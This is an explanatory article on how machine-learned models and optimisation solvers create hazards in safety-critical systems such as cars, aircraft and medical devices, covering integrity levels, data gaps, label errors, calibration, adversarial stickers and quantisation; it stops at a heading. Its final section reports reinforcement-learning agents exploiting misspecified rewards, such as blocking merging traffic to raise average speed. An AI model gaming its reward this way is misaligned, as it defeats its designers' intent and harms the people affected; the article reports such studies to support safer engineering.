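# Safety hazards of machine-learned models and optimisation solvers in critical systems

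## What are learned and solver-based components, and where do critical systems use them?

A safety-critical system is one that can injure people or cause other serious harm if it malfunctions or behaves inadequately. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists anti-lock brakes, flight controls, power-grid controllers, ventilators and radiotherapy machines among its examples. Most such systems now contain software, and most of that software is conventional, meaning that programmers wrote out its behaviour explicitly to meet stated requirements.

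Before the 1980s, the safety logic in industrial plants ran on electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected even to conventional software, because it was less transparent than wiring and a fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular condition triggered it. Industry responded with a disciplined process of specifying what the software must do, writing the program to that specification, checking one against the other, and documenting each step. IEC 61508, an international standard from the late 1990s for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, codifies this process and supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

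Two kinds of component fit the discipline awkwardly. A learned component's behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data. A solver-based component computes its output by searching for values that satisfy constraints or optimise an objective. Programmers still write plenty of code for both, but nobody writes down which output should follow from which input.

A car, for example, might use one component of each kind. A learned detector finds pedestrians in camera images and outputs their positions. An optimising planner then uses those positions to calculate the braking and steering. This cycle repeats every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 times in an hour of driving.

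### Harm, hazard and risk

IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, including injury that results from damage to property or the environment. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that when an Airbus A340 landed hard at Quito in November 2007, overran the runway and was scrapped, nobody came to harm in the standard's sense. American aviation rules count the same event as an accident. The National Academies' definition is wider and includes damage to property even when nobody is hurt.

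The standard defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", which Ladkin finds too vague to work with. He reads it, roughly, as a state from which an accident will follow if the surroundings are unfavourable. On that reading, a hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some foreseeable circumstances. The car is in such a state when it approaches a crossing at 50 km/h with a pedestrian missing from the planner's list. The hazard exists even if the pedestrian waits at the kerb and no harm follows. Usage varies, however. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and someone opening the door is the "hazardous event". On the state-based reading, the hazard is a drum turning behind an open door.

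Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it is. Ladkin shows with his bicycle why one cannot do this in a single step. He is certain to scratch himself on it sooner or later, so the probability of *some* harm is 1, and he also stands a small chance of dying under a car. Multiply the 1 by the severity of a scratch and cycling looks like using a screwdriver; multiply it by the severity of death and it looks like jumping off a building. Lundteigen's formula avoids the muddle by treating each hazardous event $i$ separately,

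$$\text{Risk}_i = F_i \times C_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the event's frequency and $C_i$ is a list of its possible consequences rather than one number. For the car, "fails to brake for a pedestrian" and "brakes hard for nobody" are separate events with separate entries. Safety is then freedom from unacceptable risk. What counts as acceptable is a social judgement, and it changes with the setting: the National Academies note that the tolerable risk for an aircraft in commercial use differs from that for the same aircraft in a military context.

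### Two ways to fail, and how rarely

A random hardware failure happens when a part fails at an unpredictable time, as when a solder joint in the brake controller cracks after years of vibration. Engineers can't predict which car will be affected, but they can often predict the failure rate across many cars. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, lists this predictable rate as the feature that distinguishes random failures.

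A systematic fault is a defect introduced during specification, design or coding. Suppose a programmer stores a car's speed in a variable that can't hold a value above 255, so that at 256 km/h the reading wraps round to zero. Every car of that model will do this whenever it reaches that speed, and replacing the part with an identical one won't help. Fixing the fault means changing the design, or a process or document behind it. The line between systematic and random faults is less clear than the definitions suggest. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objects that IEC 61508 ties random failure to hardware degradation, and asks how to classify stray photons that flip a bit in memory, where nothing has worn out.

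An integrity level grades how dependable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 has four, from SIL 1 (the least demanding) to SIL 4; road vehicles and aviation have scales of their own, ASIL and DAL. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1, and fly-by-wire flight controls the equivalent of SIL 4. For functions that work continuously as part of normal operation, as steering does, Lundteigen gives these bands:

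| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | at least $10^{-6}$, below $10^{-5}$ | at most about one in 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 4 | at least $10^{-9}$, below $10^{-8}$ | at most about one in 100 million hours (11,000 years) |

For a function that acts less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is instead the probability that it fails when it is needed. In both cases the level applies to a particular function, such as "brake when someone is in the path", not to the whole car.

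The bands do not cover everything that could go wrong with the function. Lundteigen notes that the calculated rates leave out some types of failure, and that systematic faults do not always fit into the calculation. Against systematic faults, a higher level mainly means more effort, through stricter rules on architecture, programming languages, tools and review. This matters a good deal for the detector and the planner, because when they go wrong on intact hardware, the same conditions will cause the same failure again. Component failure rates do not account for such failures.

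A safety case combines all this for one system in one use. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. For the car, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe around pedestrians on city streets in daylight below 50 km/h. Claims about the detector, the planner and the brakes would support it, each with its own test results or analysis. The top claim is limited to city streets in daylight because the evidence covers nothing else.

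### Learned components

A learned component is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and the adjustable numbers $\theta$ are called parameters. The input might be an image and the output a list of pedestrians. For example, a car's stopping distance at speed $v$ is roughly $\theta_1 v + \theta_2 v^2$, where the first term covers reaction time and the second covers braking. An engineer who measures fifty stops on a test track and picks the $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that best match them has trained a model with two parameters.

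The detector works the same way at another scale. Its developers collect images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, attach to each a correct answer $y_i$ (the label), and run an algorithm that adjusts $\theta$ to make the average error small:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong one answer is. According to the National Academies, a vision system's loss covers missed objects, wrong object types and position errors, and the system has millions or billions of parameters. Training rarely reduces the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images does not guarantee correct answers on new ones. Unlike $\theta_1$ in the stopping-distance model, which is a reaction time, a single parameter of a large neural network has no meaning that would let an engineer spot an absurd value.

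A model can also learn without labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy, which is a function from the observed state to a control action. Whether a model learns from labelled examples or from rewards, developers usually freeze its parameters before the component goes into service. The component then performs much the same arithmetic on every input.

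IEC 61508 was developed without terms for learned or solver-based components. The draft third edition, which the IEC circulated in February 2025 as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, adds definitions that cover artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image classification test on which 5 percent is considered excellent, with failure rates below $10^{-9}$ for critical subsystems, and call the gap essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The gap is real, but the two figures have different units, since the ImageNet rate is in errors per picture and the integrity levels are in dangerous failures per hour. At 36,000 cycles an hour, a ceiling of $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour allows about $3\times10^{-13}$ per cycle.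 One missed frame is seldom dangerous, because another arrives a tenth of a second later. Whether the next frame helps depends on whether the misses are independent, and clothing that makes the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame will probably make it miss them in the next.

### Solver-based components

Most problems that engineers hand to an optimising solver fit one form:

$$\text{minimise } f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x)\le 0.$$

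In the planner, $x$ lists the braking and steering commands for the next few seconds. The objective $f$ adds up things the designers want to reduce, such as harsh braking and deviation from the lane. The constraints $g$ are the conditions the plan must meet. If the car has to stay two metres from every reported pedestrian, one constraint is $2 - d(x) \le 0$, where $d(x)$ is the smallest distance to any of them under the plan. An engineer can read this requirement, unlike anything in the detector, but nobody wrote the rule that turns a street scene into a braking force.

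*Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization* (Jang and Lee, 2025) presents a solver for an important class of these problems, typical of guidance and control in aerospace. The objective is quadratic, $\tfrac12 x^TQx + q^Tx$. Linear equations can encode how the vehicle moves, and the inequalities are either linear or of the form $\lVert x_1\rVert_2 \le x_0$, which can express, for example, that the length of a thrust vector must not exceed the engine's maximum thrust. Problems in this class are convex, which means that a solution is the best overall if no nearby solution is better.

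Their solver is an interior-point method. It replaces each inequality with a penalty that grows without limit as $x$ nears the boundary, takes a step towards the solution of this softened problem, weakens the penalty, and repeats. The successive points move towards the true optimum and the loop stops once the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. So the running time depends on how many rounds the numbers of the moment require, and the loop can end in several ways. Solvers label the outcomes differently, but they come down to these:

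| Answer | What it means | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The values meet the constraints within tolerance, and no better ones exist (in non-convex problems, often only none nearby) | A plan to carry out |
| Feasible | The values meet the constraints, but better ones may exist | A usable plan, perhaps harsher than it need be |
| Infeasible | No values meet all the constraints together | Someone stepped out too close for any plan to keep two metres |
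| Time limit | The allotted time or number of rounds ran out | An unfinished plan, which may or may not keep the distance |
| Numerical failure | Rounding error or badly scaled data broke the arithmetic | No plan, and no knowledge of whether one exists |

A solver can support an "infeasible" answer with a certificate, which is data that proves no solution exists and that anyone can check without repeating the search. For example, if one constraint requires $x \ge 3$ and another requires $x \le 2$, combining them gives $3 \le 2$. Jang and Lee obtain certificates by solving a slightly larger problem that always has a solution, with two extra variables, $\tau$ and $\kappa$. If $\tau$ is positive, dividing by it recovers the optimum of the original problem; if $\kappa$ is positive, the original has no solution and the remaining values certify this. The code generators CVXGEN and QOCO instead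 assume that a feasible solution exists, and Jang and Lee report that the algorithms in both fail to converge when none does. The same street scene could therefore produce "infeasible" from one solver and "time limit" from another.

### Solving in operation and solving beforehand

The planner solves its problem again in every cycle, which control engineers call model predictive control. The car measures its own state and the pedestrians' positions, computes a plan for the next few seconds, carries out only the first 100 milliseconds, discards the rest, and starts again from new measurements. The planner computes the later part of each plan only to ensure that the first step does not leave the car without a safe next move.

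Other systems solve once, in advance, and store the result as a table or a plan that the equipment looks up or follows. The search can then take hours, and people can inspect the answer before anyone depends on it. The price is that the answer covers only the situations its makers thought to include. (Custom solvers like Jang and Lee's also have an offline phase, but what they store is the problem's structure, meaning which entries of the matrices can be non-zero. The numbers arrive in operation, and so does the answer.)

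Solvers come in a few broad families:

- Satisfiability and constraint solvers look for any assignment that meets a set of logical or combinatorial conditions, such as a signal setting in which no two trains share a track.
- Integer programming handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, typically yes-or-no choices such as whether to start a power station.
- Continuous optimisation deals with quantities that vary smoothly, like the planner's braking force. Interior-point methods belong here, as does the alternating direction method of multipliers, whose rounds are cheaper but which, Jang and Lee note, closes in slowly when the application needs high precision.
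- Iterative equation solvers have no objective at all and refine a guess until a set of equations balances, as in computing the voltages across a grid.

### Where critical systems use them

In road vehicles, learned components handle much of the perception and solvers make some of the decisions. The National Academies credit deep learning with a pivotal role in self-driving vehicles and give those of Waymo, Zoox and Cruise as examples. Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, replans about ten times a second and poses parts of the path and speed problem as quadratic programs, so the car with the 100-millisecond planner is plausible. General Motors has used model predictive control in production cars since 2018 for the narrower task of regulating engine torque.

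The clearest example of solving an optimisation problem in advance comes from aviation. ACAS X, the newer family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, uses a large table that its developers computed by dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from possible outcomes. In flight, the system estimates where the other aircraft is and looks up the scores of the possible advisories. For the version meant for unmanned aircraft, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the table in far less memory, which turns the solver's stored output into a learned component. The National Academies list avionics and unmanned aircraft among the fields now applying deep learning.

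During a rocket landing, the guidance computer has to find, in real time, a thrust profile that brings the vehicle to the ground at the right place and speed with the fuel it has left. Jang and Lee note that such problems can become infeasible depending on the specified flight time. Lars Blackmore of SpaceX wrote in 2016 that the company used CVXGEN to generate its onboard flight code for landings.

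Grid operators in the United States use integer programming to decide which power stations will run the next day, then solve a continuous optimisation problem every few minutes to set each station's output. They use learned models mostly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and feed the forecasts into these optimisations. Iterative solvers estimate the state of the network from its measurements.

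In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a learned system that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting the image. Radiotherapy planning software optimises the beams so that the tumour receives the prescribed dose and nearby organs stay below their dose limits, and staff review the plan before treatment. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump uses model predictive control to adjust background insulin every five minutes based on the patient's glucose readings, without anyone reviewing the amount first.

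## How can a learned component cause harm?

A detector can fail to report a pedestrian to the planner even when it works as built and its hardware has no faults. Engineers call the weakness behind such an error a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. It means inadequate specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken.

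*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives an early list of nine causes of these insufficiencies in a car's perception networks: training data that poorly approximate the real world, changes in the world after training, behaviour nobody can explain, rare critical situations, unreliable confidence values, brittleness, test data too similar to the training data, poor labels, and metrics that ignore safety. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) expands the list to fourteen by splitting the first cause into four and adding two: the side effects of choices made while building a model, such as the loss function, and the gaps between what developers intend, what they specify and what training produces.

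Abrecht and colleagues also describe how a cause leads to harm. If the training data contain no example of a new type of stop sign, the gap has no effect until the car meets one, which is the triggering condition. The network then fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive through the junction. If the network instead mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

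Both lists concern perception networks trained on examples, so they do not cover reinforcement learning. Neither has an entry for the effects of compressing a model to fit a vehicle's computer, a practice that has since become common for models with billions of parameters.

### Rare cases missing from the data

Training minimises a detector's average loss over the training images. A kind of object that appears in one image out of 100,000 contributes roughly one part in 100,000 to that average, so a detector that always misses it can still have a very low loss. If the object is a truck with tree trunks sticking out of the back, the detector reports no obstacle to the planner, and the vehicle keeps its speed.

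*M4World* (2026) tested this case. The researchers trained a detector on 50,000 real driving clips. Its recall, the share of real objects that a detector reports, was 1.0 percent on tree-hauling trucks. They then adapted a video-generating model with a few real clips of such trucks, generated 500 synthetic ten-second clips, and retrained the detector on the real and synthetic clips together. Recall rose to 69.7 percent. The test contained boxes for only 99 trucks, so the second figure could easily be off by ten points, but not by sixty. The bigger limitation is that the researchers knew in advance which kind of truck to look for.

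Examples of rare situations take a very long time to collect by chance. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduced a Waymo dataset of situations that occur in less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. The dataset contains about 12 hours of driving in 4,021 segments.

A learned model can also make large errors in common situations. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) scored video episodes of movement through cities for rarity and for the size of a navigation model's error. Of the 5 percent of episodes with the largest errors, only 24 percent were rare. Of the rare episodes, 14 percent were in this high-error group, about three times the overall rate. Unusual footage is therefore a sensible place to look for large errors, but collecting more of it would have missed the roughly three quarters of high-error episodes that showed ordinary scenes.

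### What an average score hides

Recall on the tree-hauling trucks rose from 1 to 70 percent, but the detector's overall score on the regular test set rose only from 66.7 to 66.8. Anyone tracking only the overall score would have missed both the defect and the repair.

The same thing can happen when two detectors have identical scores. Imagine a test with 1,000 pedestrians and a car at 50 km/h, which needs roughly 20 metres to stop:

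| Distance to pedestrian | In the test | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 m | 800 | 780 | 800 |
| 20 to 60 m | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Under 20 m | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |

Detector A misses people it will have several more chances to detect, while Detector B misses 40 percent of the people the car is about to reach.

Averages can also make a system look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away: the miss hardly affects safety, but common metrics count it like a miss directly in front of the car. One response is to weight each error $\ell_i$ by a severity $s_i$:

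$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\ell_i .$$

With a severity of 1 for pedestrians under 20 metres away and 0.01 for everyone else, detector B scores a hundred times worse than A. The formula does not determine these weights, so somebody has to choose and justify them.

Real detectors have weak spots of this kind. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding the lower body raised pedestrian miss rates by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A parked car can hide the lower body of someone about to step out from behind it.

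Accuracy is an especially poor measure of how well a model detects things that are usually absent. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) describes a system that was 95 percent accurate on stairs. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model nearly always reported no stairs. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which presents a set of street obstacles for a similar warning system, therefore reports recall separately for each class. People and cars make up 36 percent of the test objects, and a model could do well overall while missing every fire hydrant.

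Testing each danger with a separate test set works better than adding dangerous cases to the main one. Willers and colleagues point out that a test score predicts performance in service only if the test data come from the same distribution as the data in service, which is not true of a test set with many added rare cases. They also warn against overlap between training and test data. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the score partly measures memorisation. The street-scene dataset Cityscapes avoids this by assigning each city to only one of the sets.

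### Distribution shift

Even a large and varied dataset records the world only as particular sensors captured it at a particular time. Distribution shift is any difference between that data and what the model encounters in use. Abrecht and colleagues separate changes in the world, such as the arrival of electric scooters, from differences in how developers captured the data, such as another camera or synthetic images. A detector trained before scooters appeared would probably label a rider as a pedestrian, and a planner that assumes walking pace will then mispredict the rider's position two seconds ahead.

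Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for these models, and the best of them complete nearly all the tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the tasks along seven dimensions, including lighting, background, camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent, and changes to viewpoint and starting position lowered it most. These failures happened in simulation, but the same misplaced movement by a real robot arm could be a hazard to a person beside it.

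Ranking models by their scores under familiar conditions does not reliably identify the more robust ones. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), CogACT succeeded in 94 percent of unperturbed trials and AVA-VLA in 95 percent, but under perturbation their success rates fell to 58 and 50 percent. Delaying the robot's actions was among the most damaging changes across all seven models tested.

Success rates don't measure how a robot completes its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compared successful runs with and without perturbation and found that the robot's behaviour could change in ways the success rate didn't reflect. For example, a robot might still reach a cup but take a wider or jerkier path, which matters for the safety of people nearby.

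*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on physical robots. The model π0 succeeded in about 72 percent of standard trials, and its success rate fell by roughly 5 percent when the objects moved and 13 percent with unfamiliar objects. ACT, a smaller model, succeeded in 48 percent of standard trials but only 5 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects. π0's broad pre-training may help, but such training is not enough on its own, since OpenVLA and RDT-1B also had it and succeeded in only about 13 percent of standard trials.

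*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) proposes wider use of neglected driving datasets. SAM3, a recent general-purpose model for outlining objects, failed on things that are common in those datasets but absent from the standard ones. More varied data can close the gaps that developers find before release, and a detector of unfamiliar input might catch some of the others once the system is in service.

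### Features that merely correlate with the target

A network learns to use whatever in the input predicts the label. If every snowplough in the training data appears with snow on the ground, the detector may rely on the snow and miss a snowplough in a dry depot. Distribution shift then causes harm by breaking a correlation the detector depended on. Ordinary tests usually don't reveal this dependence because the test data contain the same correlation.

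Zech and colleagues (2018) measured one such case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They pooled X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the images from one and about 1 percent of those from the other. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 86 percent. A network trained on the pooled images scored 93 percent on further images from the same two hospitals, but 82 percent on images from a third source. A network could also identify the source of an image almost perfectly. These results show that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut to a high score, but they don't prove that this caused the whole drop.

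Fei and colleagues found that changing the instructions given to robot models had little effect on their success, and further experiments indicated that the models tended to disregard the instructions altogether. This is likely because the scene already reveals the task in training. Insensitivity to wording looks like robustness in a table of results, but such a robot may keep reaching for a knife after a person tells it to stop.

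Developers can train a model not to rely on a shortcut once they know about it. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups by label and by suspected shortcut, so someone must have thought of the shortcut first. They then minimised the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Combined with stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, this improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks.

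### Labelling errors

Training treats the labels as correct. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a training image, the loss rises when the detector reports that pedestrian, so training pushes the detector towards not reporting them. Missing labels in a test set also hide failures, because the test does not count a miss when the detector fails to report a pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked.

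Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four well-known datasets, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. This increase overstates how much the original annotators missed, because many of the added objects are small, crowded or partly hidden, and some lie in regions they had marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose new labels have high confidence, the original annotators missed 961, or 2.4 percent.

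The choice of labels greatly changed the measured performance. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's own labels, scored 74.7 against the original labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, overtaking YOLOv8-L. Rankings on the other datasets stayed mostly the same. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) estimates that 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate.

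It is less clear how much bad labels harm the trained detector. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) deleted half of KITTI's training boxes, and the score fell only from 0.629 to 0.518. *Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection* (2020) shifted 30 percent of the boxes, which raised a person detector's miss rate by less than one point. But both experiments introduced errors at random. Real annotators tend to miss small and half-hidden people, and consistently omitting them trains the detector to treat such people as background. The experiments therefore probably understate the danger to pedestrians who are hard to see.

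Cleaning the training labels can improve a detector. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) reports that relabelling 7,601 training frames by hand cut the miss rate from 11.63 to 7.45 percent. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023), a detector trained on 6,227 images with unmodified labels performed slightly better than one trained on 12,454 images with errors in 20 percent of the labels. Finding the errors automatically is harder. Penquitt and colleagues found that the best methods still missed up to 66 percent of them. They got better results on KITTI with a very simple method, which ranks a detector's apparent false alarms by confidence and sends the top ones to a reviewer. It found 62 percent of the label errors, and 57 percent of its proposals were real errors.

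### Confidence that does not match error rates

Most networks give each output a confidence score that looks like a probability. A network is calibrated if about 90 percent of the outputs with 90 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Other components may rely on calibration. Suppose a car's camera network reports a clear road with 99 percent confidence, and its radar reports a person with 90 percent. If the car treats the two as independent and starts from even odds, the combined odds are $99/9 = 11$ to 1 in favour of a clear road. But if the camera network is right only 70 percent of the time in fog, using 70 percent instead of 99 changes the odds to almost 4 to 1 in favour of a person.

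The usual measure of the mismatch sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about driving scenes, first with clean images and then with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. On questions about the objects in a scene, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and raised its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 49.5 to 63.4 percent. If the model was overconfident throughout, as gaps of this size suggest, its average confidence was about 92 percent on clean images and 93 percent in glare, so it did not fall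 with accuracy.

A model can be well calibrated on average even if its uncertainty scores for individual answers barely separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation. In glare, DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving, became slightly more accurate and better calibrated, but its AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9 percent, which is close to guessing. A car could not use these uncertainty scores to decide which answers to distrust.

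The standard repair is to rescale the confidence values using data held back from training. This corrects the average, but rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence cannot better separate right answers from wrong ones. Abrecht and colleagues also note that calibration degrades on unfamiliar data. Mammen and colleagues instead emphasised the image regions that received most of the model's attention. This recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen had lost to glare, but it lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, another of the five models, on those questions under every condition.

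### Small changes, hostile changes and flicker

Networks can react strongly to changes a person would barely notice. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness and cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose, usually by calculating which small changes raise the network's error fastest.

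An attacker can make a classifier misread a road sign by altering the sign, without access to the car's computer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) designed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign in 84.8 percent of video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. They knew the classifier's parameters and gave it images cropped to the sign, so attacking a complete driving system would be harder. Still, misclassifying a stop sign in this way puts a car in a hazardous state.

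Training a model on adversarial inputs makes it more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) raised accuracy under attack on a set of small photographs from 3.5 to 45.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) later reached 74 percent under attack with far more computing power. These results hold for pixel changes up to a fixed size, which stickers can exceed.

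Learned models can also be brittle without an attacker, failing from one video frame to the next. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar and colleagues (2019) collected short runs of frames that human reviewers judged nearly identical. They counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on every frame in the run. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points.

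Whether a flickering detection becomes a hazard depends on the component that receives it. Many systems pass detections to a tracker, which reports an object only after seeing it several times, so as to filter out false alarms. Suppose the tracker requires three frames in a row, at ten frames a second, and the detector finds a particular pedestrian in each frame with probability $p$, independently. The expected number of frames before the tracker reports the pedestrian is

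$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ the average wait is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. A reliable detector would have taken 0.3 seconds. If the tracker instead accepts any two detections within three frames, the average wait drops to under five frames, but the tracker also accepts more false alarms, so the car brakes more often when nobody is there.

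### Differences between the trained and the deployed model

Developers usually train and test a model on large computers, then convert it to run on a small one. The conversion often includes quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so each number stored this way must be rounded to one of them.

Reducing a model's numerical precision to make it faster can stop it from working. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) converted a cucumber detector to 8 bits. It ran 2.4 times as fast on a small computer but returned no detections on any image. The detector's output stored pixel coordinates and confidence values together on one shared 8-bit scale. If the coordinates go up to 640, the values that scale can represent are about 2.5 apart, so every confidence between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. Keeping the last part of the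 network at full precision restored the detections but reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times.

In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) converted four robot models to lower numerical precision and ran each on 190 or 200 simulated trials per set of tasks. With its stored parameters at 8 bits, OpenVLA-OFT handled one set as well as before. When the intermediate values were also at 8 bits, its success rate on that set fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent. Two other models lost at most 1.5 percentage points on any set with the same change. Restoring full precision in a single output layer of OpenVLA-OFT, which holds 28,672 of the model's roughly seven billion parameters, brought its success rate almost back to normal. A failure this severe is easy to notice and the repair can be small, but a developer has to find the right layer for each model.

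The standard test can miss smaller losses. In more than 180,000 simulated trials, *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) found that compressed models with no significant loss on LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on a perturbed version of the tasks. *Recti-Q* (2026) found the same pattern in image classifiers, where 4-bit conversion barely changed accuracy on ordinary images but lowered one network's accuracy by 5.6 points when the contrast changed. *LoopQ* also reports that one model crashed and brought down the server when a value on a single frame exceeded the largest number the format could hold. The compression method's average error on recorded data had not revealed this problem.

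In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a converted ship detector missed about 8 percentage points more ships, mainly because its confidence values had dropped and more ships fell below the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold recovered most of them. Numerical precision is not always the cause of such losses. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) attributes a loss of 3.24 points to a probable difference in how two software libraries resample an image, which is a bug that retraining will not fix.

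Mixed precision has worked on physical robots. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *FoldQuantVLA*, kept selected layers at 8 bits and the rest at 4. In 80 trials of each version, the success rate was 92.5 percent, compared with 80.0 percent when every layer used 4 bits, and the robot's computer needed one extra millisecond. Speed also matters for safety, because a correct detection that arrives after the car should have braked is as bad as a miss.

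### Rewards that fail to capture the task

Reinforcement learning favours whichever policy earns the most reward under the rules developers wrote, whether or not that policy does what they wanted. Suppose a simulated car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision, in trials of one minute. A fast policy covers 900 metres and collides in one trial out of twenty, so it averages $900 - 0.05 \times 100 = 895$ points. A cautious policy covers 700 metres and never collides, so it averages 700 points, and training will favour the fast policy.

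The designers could raise the penalty, and above 4,000 points the cautious policy scores higher. But early in training the car may collide in half its trials, and with that penalty it would average well below zero. A car that never moves scores zero, so training can settle on staying still and never reach cautious driving.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied misspecified rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and blood-glucose management. In one traffic task, they wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded high average speed. Policies with small networks behaved acceptably. A policy with a larger network learned to keep motorway traffic fast by using self-driving cars to block other cars from joining, which left those on the slip road waiting indefinitely. More capable agents often earned more of the specified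 reward but did worse at the intended task, so a reward that worked for one model may fail for a more capable one. In some cases, performance on the intended task dropped abruptly as capability increased.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reduced such failures in several simulators, including traffic and glucose control, by penalising a policy for deviating from a reference policy that already behaved reasonably. The method requires a decent reference policy, and a stronger penalty limits how much the new policy can improve on it.

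## How can a solver cause harm?

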